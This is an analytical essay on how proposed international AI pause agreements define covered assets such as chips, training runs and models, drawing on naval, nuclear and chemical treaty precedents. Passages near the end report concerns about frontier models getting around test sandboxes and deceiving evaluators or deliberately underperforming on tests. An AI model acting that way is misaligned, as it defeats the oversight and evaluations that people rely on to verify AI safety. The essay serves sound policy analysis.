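# Defining covered assets in AI pause and disarmament agreements

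## What an agreement to limit AI has to define

In an agreement to limit artificial intelligence (AI), states accept duties about developing, possessing or using AI systems. Researchers and campaigners have written several drafts since 2023, but no state has adopted any of them. Every draft has to define its covered assets, which are the things its duties apply to. These can include chips, data centres, training runs, trained models, machines in chip factories and even research methods.

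Defining what an agreement covers is harder for AI than for most weapons. A nuclear warhead has one use, whereas the chips behind the most capable AI models also run translation services and medical software. A finished model is a file that anyone who holds it can copy. The danger most drafters have in mind, a machine far more capable than people at every mental task, does not exist yet, so nobody can define it by its parts.

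### How an AI model comes about

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, programs that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer through a very long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers the program multiplies by are the model's weights. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights or more, and developers set them through training rather than by hand. They start from arbitrary values and feed the network batches of examples from a large body of data, much of it text. The network predicts the next word, the program measures how far off the prediction was, and a procedure calculates which way to move each weight to reduce the error. It then moves all the weights slightly and takes the next batch. A training run repeats these steps over trillions of words.

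Besides data, a training run needs algorithms and chips. The algorithms cover the layout of the network, the procedure that adjusts the weights, and the methods for selecting data and splitting work among machines. The chips are specialised processors that do very many multiplications at once, and developers of frontier models (the most capable of their day) link thousands of them in a data centre. Better algorithms can partly substitute for chips because they let a developer reach the same capability with less computation. The run produces the file of weights. Developers then usually put the model through post-training, shorter runs that teach it to follow instructions or to work through problems step by step.

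Running the finished model to answer a user's question is called inference, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged. The most detailed of the drafts, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), legally separates inference from training by defining a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, whatever the method. Under this definition, even an afternoon of fine-tuning counts as training, but wording a request to a finished model more cleverly (prompting) does not, however much it improves the answers.

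The test is clear on paper, but the same chips can both train and run models, so monitors under the draft must first determine which a data centre is doing. The distinction may also matter less in future. Scher and colleagues point to OpenAI's o-series models, which gain ability by spending more computation on each answer, as an early sign that large training runs may not remain the only way to get a more capable system.

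FLOP (floating-point operations) is the total number of arithmetic steps performed, while FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is the speed at which they are performed. One NVIDIA H100, a common AI chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, or about 8.5 × 10^19 FLOP over a day (86,400 seconds). A thousand such chips would perform about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP in ten days, and ten chips would need a thousand days to reach the same total. Real runs fall short of peak speed, and Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates that chips achieve half of it.

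A limit in FLOP applies to a run, and a limit in FLOP/s applies to hardware. An agreement can use the hardware limit to support the limit on runs. If no one may keep more than a small amount of computing speed hidden from inspectors, a forbidden run on hidden chips becomes too slow to be worth attempting.

### The drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) drafts a full treaty, taking some principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties and from another AI treaty proposal of the same year. It sets two thresholds in FLOP. States would prohibit AI systems above the higher threshold and regulate those between the two. A separate clause bans AI at or above human level, regardless of the computation involved. States would report their own large concentrations of hardware, meet at least once a year to review the thresholds, and negotiate in good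 faith to create an agency that would enforce the other provisions.

Other proposals are closer to policy plans than to treaty texts. *A Narrow Path* (2024), which Miotti also contributed to, sets out a plan to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) argues for blocking human-level general AI and superintelligence and building other kinds of AI instead. Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025) describe a "pause button" that works by controlling access to computing power.

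Scher and colleagues wrote their draft at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that thinks superintelligence built with present methods is likely to kill everyone. The draft, published in November 2025, has fifteen articles with commentary. It puts an Executive Council at the top, which at first includes only the United States and China and decides by consensus. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body carries out inspections and keeps the technical definitions up to date. Either council member can veto its decisions.

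MIRI's *Summary* goes article by article through the agreement's three main sets of restrictions. States prohibit training runs above one threshold and require approval and monitoring for smaller ones. They gather chip clusters above a fairly small size into monitored facilities and put chip factories under supervision. They also restrict research that would make general AI more capable or make the other limits impossible to verify. The three sets depend on each other. If states capped training but left research unrestricted, permitted training runs would produce increasingly capable AI as algorithms improved.

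Both drafts define the danger, but the duties that states could actually check apply to its precursors. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector can't measure that in time, so their draft presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the limits and without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence, which removes the need to prove that aim. Miotti openly calls his compute thresholds imperfect proxies. The quality of either agreement depends on how well its chosen precursors stand in for the danger.

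The numbers are also provisional. Scher and colleagues call theirs best guesses and note that a real treaty might leave them out, as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to later arrangements between each state and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Both drafts set their outright ban at 10^24 FLOP, but they count operations differently. Miotti counts 32-bit operations, while Scher and colleagues count either 16-bit equivalents or operations in the format actually used, whichever gives the higher figure.

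### Pause, disarmament and the duties in between

A pause agreement stops or limits further development and may leave existing systems in use. A disarmament agreement requires parties to give up or destroy assets they already have. MIRI's draft is mostly a pause. It mainly prohibits new large-scale training, allows existing models to stay in use, and does not require parties to destroy existing chips.

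Scher and colleagues argue that a pause is enough only while no existing model could cause a catastrophe simply by running. Once such a model exists, or one that can do much of the work of AI research, an agreement has to control inference too, which takes more invasive measures. They also consider the objection that leaving the chips in place is reckless because a state that broke the agreement could quickly start a large training run. If the parties dismantled the chips and the factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give the others time to intervene. Scher and colleagues accept the shorter warning time in order to keep useful AI, and rely on verification and the will to enforce. That judgement is more political than technical, and it was made about the models of 2025.

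Miotti's treaty is harder to classify. Its abstract describes a ban on development, but its second article, read literally, requires disarmament, because it has states prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above the cap and makes no exception for systems older than the treaty.

Between leaving an asset alone and destroying it lie several other duties.

| Duty | What a party must do | Instance in the drafts |
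|---|---|---|
| Prohibit | Refrain from it and stop others under its jurisdiction | Training runs above the upper threshold (both drafts) |
| Cap | Keep a quantity below a ceiling | Computing power outside monitored sites (Scher and colleagues) |
| Declare | Report what exists and where | Large concentrations of advanced hardware (Miotti) |
| Monitor | Admit inspectors or instruments | Mid-sized training runs and chip factories (MIRI) |
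| Move to a declared site | Bring it to one of a few known facilities | Larger chip clusters (MIRI) |
| Destroy | Put it beyond use while others watch | No general duty, but oversight wherever a party scraps chips (MIRI) |

Prohibitions, declarations and destruction each require something different from a definition. Under a prohibition, a developer has to be able to tell before starting a training run whether it is covered. A declaration needs a counting rule, so that two honest officials arrive at the same total. Destruction requires a definition that covers only things inspectors can find in full. They can reasonably hope to find all the chips, but they are unlikely to find all the files.

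An asset can also be exempt from one duty and subject to another. For example, an operator might use a data centre with a few thousand H100 chips only to run DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Under MIRI's draft, the operator could keep answering users' questions with the model indefinitely, but the chips would have to sit in a monitored facility where inspectors can confirm what they are doing, and the owner could not sell them abroad without approval. Training the model further would count as post-training, which has its own limit. Under Miotti's treaty, merely keeping the model would be a violation, because Scher and colleagues estimate that its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly four times the cap (leaving aside which number format counts). Whether the data centre is covered therefore depends on which duty, and which part of the data centre, is meant.

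### Where the diplomacy stands in December 2026

Governments are far from an agreement to limit AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. At the time, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led a first round in the United States in September. Xi's state visit to Washington followed and ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

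The US and Chinese governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are almost identical except for the name of the subject. The Chinese text uses "AI", while the American text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reproduces a statement in which China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", though it kept its own. This difference would affect what a treaty covers, because a ban on superintelligence in MIRI's sense would apply only to systems that nobody has built, whereas a ban in the White House's sense would apply to all AI, including spellcheckers.

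The incident channel poses a smaller problem of definition, since an incident is an event and the duty to report it need not involve any asset, but the two sides still have much to settle. Stephen Wu, an investor interviewed by AFP for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text would define an incident at all, and whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would qualify. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report incidents, and then a common threshold for telling the other side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that in mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel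 or what would follow an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human involved, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Nobody defined "major", and the Americans did not explain how much human involvement is enough. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that a commander might approve a whole operation once or have to confirm each strike. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI but no limits specific to military systems. Trump also promised "joint guardrails" with Xi. When NBC asked him what guardrails on a minimal basis would mean, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

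Some government texts from the same weeks single out AI assets in order to keep them out of a rival's hands. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, a measure that Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) lists among the new sources of friction. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, India and the United Kingdom, also signed a declaration on the AI supply chain. etnet's *美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026) reported that it protects goods, software and know-how whose theft or transfer would give a hostile party a material military or intelligence advantage. The governments that wrote these definitions can change them without the rival's consent, whereas a mutual limit needs terms that the rival also accepts and can check. The accord that leading American AI companies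 signed at the White House in September does not supply such terms either, since it is voluntary and concerns the companies' own controls and auditors.

MIRI expects states to approach a full agreement in stages, and the incident channel resembles one part of an early stage, in which senior officials on both sides get secure lines to each other. MIRI's plan combines that step with periodic disclosure of hardware and advance notice of major training runs. Those two duties would force the governments to define what counts as a chip and a training run, but the September announcements contain neither duty. The two sides set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*; it is unclear whether it produced a text. Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting of the year in December. Before Shenzhen, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution had told AFP that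 an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

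## Four ways to draw the line: by list, quantity, purpose or capability

An agreement could cover an AI model by list, because an annex names it; by quantity, because its training took more than a stated number of operations; by purpose, because its developer built it to break into power grids; or by capability, because it can break into power grids, whatever its developer intended. Arms treaties have used all four kinds of definition, often two or three in the same text. Their record with ships, bombs and chemicals shows much of what drafters can expect from each kind when applied to AI.

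### Lists

A definition by list applies to whatever it names, and inspectors only have to match each item to its name on the list. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty for its table naming the ships to scrap, but the rule that bound the three largest navies was broader. In the British Foreign Office's edition (FCDO, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, 1924), Article II refers to a list of the ships each power may keep (18 American, 22 British and ten for each of the others) and requires the United States, the British Empire and Japan to dispose of "all other capital ships, built or building".

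A list of forbidden items misses anything its drafters forgot or did not know about. The 1922 negotiators listed what was allowed instead, so the treaty also ruled out ships that were still being built or planned. Thirteen of the 28 American ships in the first batch for scrapping have an age of zero in the table because shipyards had not finished them, and the Japanese entry includes eight ships that nobody had started.

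Outsiders could check much of this from a harbour, since a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide. The treaty also defined scrapping. Within six months the owner had to remove a ship's guns, ammunition, range-finders and other fighting equipment, and within eighteen months sink it, break it up or turn it into a target. The main way to get around such a list is to convert a listed item into something else. Article XIII prohibited this for scrapped ships, except that each power could turn two of them into aircraft carriers. The United States used this exception for *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, both of which are in its scrapping table. The ships that the list covered unnecessarily were mostly old ones, such as the twenty-year-old *Maine*, whose loss barely weakened the US Navy.

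Models would be harder to identify by name than ships. A developer who fine-tunes a listed model for an afternoon has a different file, and the annex would have to specify whether it still counts as the same model. A list of permitted items avoids that problem. Scher and colleagues use one for training methods, allowing the larger approved runs to employ only whitelisted techniques. The drawback is that harmless new techniques stay forbidden until someone adds them to the list.

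### Quantities

A definition by quantity covers anything above a set number on a stated scale. The Washington treaty used a list for existing ships and quantities for future ones. A new warship other than an aircraft carrier counted as a capital ship if it displaced more than 10,000 tons or carried a gun with a caliber above eight inches. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons.

A ship's displacement is its weight, which changes with what is on board, so the negotiators had to choose what to include. They settled on "standard displacement", the weight of the ship when complete, fully crewed and ready for sea, with ammunition, food and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. No ship was ever in this condition, as the naval-history blog Naval Gazing (2018) points out. The compromise narrowed the gap between American ships, which needed fuel for long distances,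 and Italian ships, which did not.

Foreign observers could not weigh the ships they saw, and Naval Gazing describes extensive cheating on tonnage, with Japan's *Mogami*-class cruisers probably the worst case. Navies could also avoid the limits lawfully. The treaty's definition of an aircraft carrier started at 10,000 tons, so smaller carriers did not count towards a navy's carrier allowance, and Japan designed the *Ryūjō* at about 8,000 tons. In 1930 the powers removed this minimum, and the new definition, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, applies to a carrier "whatever its displacement".

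The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned American and Soviet underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Each country could record the other's tests on seismometers, but the signal from an explosion of a given size varies with the density and water content of the rock. To account for this, the two governments agreed to test only at designated sites, exchange geological data about those sites and share the yields of some tests so that each side could calibrate its instruments, according to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history published online by the Federation of American Scientists.

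They also accepted that weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. Under a written understanding, one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, though either side could ask for consultations about them. Both governments said in 1976 that they would observe the limit, but neither ratified the treaty until 1990, after joint verification experiments that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as successful. The new protocol provided for on-site inspection of any test with a planned yield above 35 kilotons, less than a quarter of the limit, which left room for error on both sides.

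A quantity limit also gives people a reason to divide one large thing into several small ones. The two governments faced this problem in a companion treaty for peaceful explosions, such as those for engineering projects. According to Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, they kept the 150-kiloton limit because a peaceful device is not essentially different from a weapon. The treaty text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library allows a group of explosions to exceed 150 kilotons in total only if the other side can identify each one and determine its yield, and it caps the group at 1.5 megatons. A limit on training runs needs a similar rule, or a developer could report one long run as ten short ones.

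Even a complete ban has a practical threshold, set by what the instruments can identify. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, accused China of a secret nuclear test in June 2020. The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* quotes his claim that China used "decoupling", a way of weakening the seismic signal. Robert Floyd, who heads the test-ban treaty's organisation, says its monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that he was commenting on two events far below that level, whose cause nobody could assess with confidence from the network's data alone.

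Some quantity thresholds guide inspections but are not limits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium of lower enrichment. States may hold much more than this under inspection. The agency uses the figures to decide how often inspectors must visit so that nobody can divert a significant quantity between visits.

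Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, disputes the common belief that these quantities are the minimum needed for a weapon. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore estimates that if the IAEA did the same, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and the agency is already short of money. A change would therefore be politically difficult even if the physics supported it. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency's advisers proposed the numbers in 1977 as provisional guidelines for planning, and they are still in use almost half a century later. Governments may find it similarly hard to revise a "best guess" for AI once budgets and staffing depend on it.

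### Counting rules

When nobody can check the quantity that matters, a counting rule assigns a number by convention. The Washington treaty, for example, let ships already in service keep the tonnage their own navies had given them under national systems of measurement.

The best-known counting rules concern nuclear bombers. A satellite can photograph a bomber on a runway, but the bombs and missiles it would carry may be in a bunker. In the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore assigned each bomber a set number of warheads. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, for up to 150 such bombers, although each could be equipped to carry as many as twenty. A bomber without those missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold. New START, the 2010 successor,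 counted every deployed heavy bomber as one warhead. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Trump administration had refused to keep observing New START after it expired.

A rule like this lets the two sides agree on a total without opening their bunkers, but the total no longer matches the real arsenal. An empty bomber counts the same as a loaded one. A government that wants more warheads within its limit has a reason to put them on aircraft, where the rule undercounts them. The START negotiators had some reason to tolerate this, because bombers take hours to arrive and their crews can turn back.

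Under MIRI's draft, a broken or surplus AI chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction. This overstates the owner's usable computing power, but it means the owner can't account for missing chips simply by claiming they were broken or scrapped.

### Purpose

A definition by purpose covers things that someone makes or keeps for a stated use. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the most complete version. Article II treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine and protection against chemical attack.

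The criterion covers weapons that are not on any list. Chlorine is not in the convention's schedules, the lists of chemicals that trigger declarations and inspections, because waterworks and factories everywhere use it. But a barrel of chlorine that soldiers drop on a town is still a chemical weapon. A waterworks needs no exemption for its chlorine, because the definition does not count it as a weapon in the first place.

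Outsiders cannot see an intention, so in practice much depends on the condition about types and quantities. A laboratory may well hold a few grams of nerve agent to test gas masks, but it would not need several tonnes for that. The parties forbid chemicals by purpose, but their routine inspections rely mostly on the schedules of listed chemicals and on declared quantities. The natural way to evade the ban is therefore to claim a permitted purpose, especially at a factory that really does make pesticides.

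Drafters can make a purpose easier to check by tying it to something physical. The Washington treaty did not limit merchant ships, but it forbade governments to prepare them in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by strengthening decks for guns of up to six inches. It defined an aircraft carrier as a warship designed for the "specific and exclusive" purpose of carrying aircraft, and required that aircraft be able to take off from and land on it. Because the purpose had to be exclusive, a cruiser with a flight deck at one end would fall outside the definition.

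Defining covered assets by purpose works poorly for advanced AI, partly because a general model has no single purpose and partly because a company could build a dangerous superintelligence while trying to cure cancer. Scher and colleagues see this difficulty in the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which forbids the use of lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently. They point out that this wording does not stop anyone from making such a device by accident, and they want an AI agreement that also prevents accidental development.

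China regulates by use, which is easier to observe than intention. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that China's binding rules on generative AI apply when a company provides a service to the public in mainland China. The authorities can then inspect training data and algorithms. A public service is hard to conceal, but the rules can miss a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Zhao added that publishing a model's weights for download may not clearly count as providing a service.

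### Capability

A definition by capability covers anything that can do a specified thing, regardless of anyone's intentions. This approach has worked tolerably for missiles. In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The treaty defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which it had been tested, and a cruise missile's as the distance it could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel. Each side could watch the other's tests and do much of the calculation itself. But the two governments later argued for years about one Russian cruise missile, whose range Russia put at 480 kilometres and the United States at more than 500. The dispute was unresolved when the treaty ended in 2019.

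Most people who want to limit AI want to limit what it can do. MIRI accordingly defines superintelligence by capability, as an AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. The definition does not depend on any particular technology, so it would still apply to a new kind of program with that capability. It also makes the purpose of the agreement clear to the parties.

The definition is unusable as a test, however, because the only conclusive demonstration would be the event that the agreement exists to prevent. Whether a model meets the definition also depends on the state of the world. If governments improved their defences against engineered diseases, a model that had met the definition might no longer meet it, even if its weights stayed the same. The wording also leaves out an AI that could not destroy humanity by itself but could show a small group of people how to do it. Elsewhere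 in their paper, Scher and colleagues describe superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, which covers a different set of systems. A machine that was brilliant at biology and strategy but bad at poetry could meet the treaty definition but not this one.

The draft deals with this by, in effect, inferring a developer's purpose from a quantity. It presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits in Article IV without authorisation is aiming at superintelligence. This links a breach that inspectors can measure to the draft's central prohibition, Article I, which bars every party from developing superintelligence or seeking to.

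Suppose a hospital group trains a diagnostic model, miscounts its operations and ends slightly above the limit. Under the definition, the run counts as aimed at superintelligence, and the article gives the group no way to prove otherwise. Neither Article II nor Article IV has a tolerance for slight, unintended breaches like the one that accompanied the 150-kiloton limit. The draft does include some safeguards. A party that discovers such a run must report and halt it, but the run may resume with the technical body's approval, and a dispute process is supposed to come before the harsher responses. The hospital group could also have asked in advance, since the body can authorise medical and other safe projects above the limit. But a party could still use the presumption as a pretext for coercion.

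Conversely, the presumption does not apply to someone who tries to build superintelligence with a method that stays under the limits. That person still violates Article I, but the accuser has to prove that they were trying to build superintelligence.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* breaks capability into parts. The systems he wants to block combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can be extremely intelligent, in his sense, without being general or autonomous, and a self-driving car can be autonomous without being general. Designers can comply by leaving out one of the three, and regulators can check for these properties rather than for the ability to cause human extinction. The definition would also allow most of the AI systems people now find useful.

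The test's main weakness is that autonomy often comes from software outside the model. A programmer can make a model that only answers questions considerably more autonomous within a day by repeatedly feeding its answers back to it as new instructions and connecting it to a browser and a bank account. An inspector who had certified the model as a tool would have certified only one component of the resulting system. The test also requires a numerical threshold for "high" on each of the three scales, and nobody has agreed on the scales. Aguirre's plan also caps computing power, so it does not rest on the three-part test alone.

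Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed a capability trigger in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". As Zhao described it to The Indian Express, an independent evaluator would work inside the laboratory with the same access as an employee, including ongoing access to the training pipelines. Checkpoints would take effect once a model demonstrated specified dangerous capabilities. Existing models could keep running and new training could continue until then, so the trigger would burden fewer harmless projects than a fixed limit on computation.

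By the time a model demonstrates a dangerous capability, though, it already exists. That may be soon enough for a company deciding whether to take the next step, but not for an agreement between rivals, because the model file could already have been moved elsewhere. A rule based on demonstrated capability also gives developers a reason not to test thoroughly, much as a government under the 1987 missile treaty could keep a missile's declared range down by testing it at short distances. The evaluator's continuing access is meant to counter that incentive. Between the United States and China, such access would mean one government's representatives, or people it trusts, observing the other's most valuable research from the inside. Amodei did not offer access on those terms. According to Zhao, the essay pairs pacing with measures to preserve the American lead, including blocking chip sales to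 China.

### The argument for proxies

If nobody can define dangerous capabilities in a form that inspectors can use, an agreement has to limit something else. Scher and colleagues say they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but they chose computation because it is an available proxy. They argue, roughly, that the danger lies in what an AI can do, which nobody can know before training it. An agreement therefore has to limit a measurable input instead, and the amount of computation is the best one available. This argument also assumes that it is too late to act once the AI exists, and that computation tracks capability closely enough.

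The claim that danger lies in capability is nearly true by definition for superintelligence, but only partly true for AI in general, because harm also depends on how a model behaves and what it can reach. On 1 September 2026 China's cyberspace regulator called for vigilance about frontier models getting around sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test them. Two equally capable models can differ in whether they try to get around a sandbox. MIRI's draft allows for such differences in behaviour in one place, where it says the technical body may pause a monitored run over worrying "capabilities or behaviors". Capability is still the sensible concern for a ban meant to prevent the worst case, because a little further training can change a model's behaviour.

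Before training a model, developers can forecast fairly well how its average error will fall as they add computation. But as Scher and colleagues argue, developers cannot confidently forecast which particular abilities the model will have, which is what a treaty official would need to know.

Evidence from 2026 makes the problem look worse, because testers have trouble measuring the strongest models even after training. Scher and colleagues point to AI systems' growing ability to complete long tasks. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures this ability by finding the tasks a model completes half the time and estimating how long they take a skilled person. In May 2026, in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Its result for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model,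 was 16 hours or more. If an agreement had set its limit at 40 hours, nobody could have used this test to tell whether the model was above or below it.

Models may also perform differently when they are being tested. The AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from China's technical committee on cybersecurity standards, names models that deceive evaluators as a risk. Success on a dangerous task proves that a model can do it, but failure may only mean that the model deliberately underperformed or that the tester did not know how to prompt it. A trigger set well inside the range that current tests cover could therefore still be useful, but a safety certificate based on the same tests would provide little assurance.

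Whether it is too late to act once the AI exists depends on who has it. If inspectors are present during the run, they can test intermediate versions and stop the run before it finishes. MIRI's draft provides for this in the middle band of training runs, where the technical body can ask for copies of the model during training. An input limit is indispensable against a developer who has let nobody in, since inspectors will have no intermediate versions to test. The argument therefore supports using computation to decide which runs to inspect and, as a precaution, banning runs above some level, but it does not show that capability tests are useless below that level.

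The main weakness of a limit on training computation is that computation is an imperfect measure of capability. Scher and colleagues compare their training limit to the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, which is a fair precedent for writing a number into a treaty. But kilotons measure destructive power directly. A 150-kiloton explosion would do as much damage today as in 1974, while a training run of a given size produces a better model each year as methods improve. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a practice called distillation, and so gain capability that the small run's operation count does not reflect. Computation can remain a useful proxy only if the parties revise the limit or restrict the research that makes it less effective, and MIRI's draft does both.

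### What counts as AI

All these definitions depend on what counts as "AI". MIRI's draft defines it as any computer system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning, or that acts in the physical, social or digital world. Scher and colleagues adapted this wording from Senator Chuck Grassley's bill to protect whistleblowers in the AI industry. A broad definition does little harm in that bill because it only protects more people. They concede that it may be too broad for their purpose and want refinements that would exclude spellcheck and image recognition.

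A person who corrects spelling is using cognition, so on a literal reading a spellchecker is AI. This has no effect in most of the draft, because the quantity thresholds exclude spellcheckers. A program that looks words up in a dictionary involves no training, and a small neural network that corrects typing on a phone needs far too little training to reach even the monitoring threshold. The broad definition becomes a problem when another term relies on it without a numerical limit. The draft defines "AI hardware" as all computer hardware for training and running AIs, including power supplies and cooling equipment. By that wording, a laptop that runs a spellchecker is AI hardware, and any duty that used the term without a size limit would apply to ordinary offices.

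Scher and colleagues defend their broad definition of AI by arguing that a ban on machine learning alone might push researchers towards methods outside the definition. But their operative terms are narrower. A planning program that engineers write by hand as a large set of explicit rules, with no neural network, would count as AI because it performs tasks that require planning, and as superintelligence if it became capable enough. The training limits, however, apply to processes that optimise an AI's parameters, which the draft explains as the settings of a neural network. Nobody optimised any parameters to make this program, so there was no training run, no operations to count and no breach of Article IV. The presumption about the developer's aim does not arise either.

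The rules on covered chip clusters would still apply to this program if it needed a large enough set of AI chips, and the restrictions on research might apply to the people who wrote it. If it ran on ordinary computers, only the general ban on superintelligence would apply, and that ban's definition of superintelligence is untestable. Scher and colleagues accept that a method needing far less computation would probably force the parties to update the agreement and would make enforcement much harder. No such method is known to rival today's neural networks. For existing systems, coverage depends almost entirely on what counts as a training run and how the parties count its operations.

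## Training runs and training compute

A developer can estimate the size of a training run before starting it:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Nearly all the parameters are weights. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads, on average slightly shorter than an English word. The six is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. The network multiplies every weight by an incoming signal and adds the product to a sum, which takes two operations. Working out the corrections to the weights takes about four more, because the program has to calculate how the error depends on each weight and on the signals between layers. Researchers at OpenAI popularised the formula in a 2020 paper on how models improve with scale. It leaves out some smaller computations, such as comparing the tokens of a long text with one another.

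MIRI's draft requires a state to report any training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and to get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. It prohibits post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP and all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. The table applies these limits to three models. The times assume 16 H100 chips, the most computing power the draft allows outside monitored sites, running at half their peak speed for 8-bit arithmetic.

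| Parameters | Training tokens | FLOP | Under MIRI's draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^21 | Free of reporting and approval | 4 days |
| 7 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^22 | Reported, approved and monitored | 2 months |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | Prohibited | 12.6 years |

The 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter cases match Meta's Llama 2 7B (2023) and Llama 3 70B (2024). A developer would have to stop training a 70-billion-parameter model after about 2.4 trillion tokens to stay below the ban's threshold.

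### Counting the operations

The formula uses the number of parameters active for each token, which can be far smaller than the model's total. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token. With 37 billion parameters and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues report. An official who used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times too high. The draft avoids this mistake by counting the mathematical operations actually performed.

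Inspectors can check a declared total in two ways. They can repeat the developer's calculation, because the advance report must include all the training code and data as well as the estimate. They can also multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. The two results should roughly agree, and a large gap may mean that the chips were also used for something else.

The formula's estimate and the number of operations actually performed won't agree exactly. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later, which can raise the work from six operations per weight and token to about eight. A run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP by the formula would then perform nearly 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Since the draft counts operations performed, this run would be illegal, even though the model learns nothing more from the repeated work. MIRI's *Considerations for setting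 the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* acknowledges that such accounting still needs precise definitions. An annex could settle this in a sentence, but it would have to do so before anyone trained a model near the limit.

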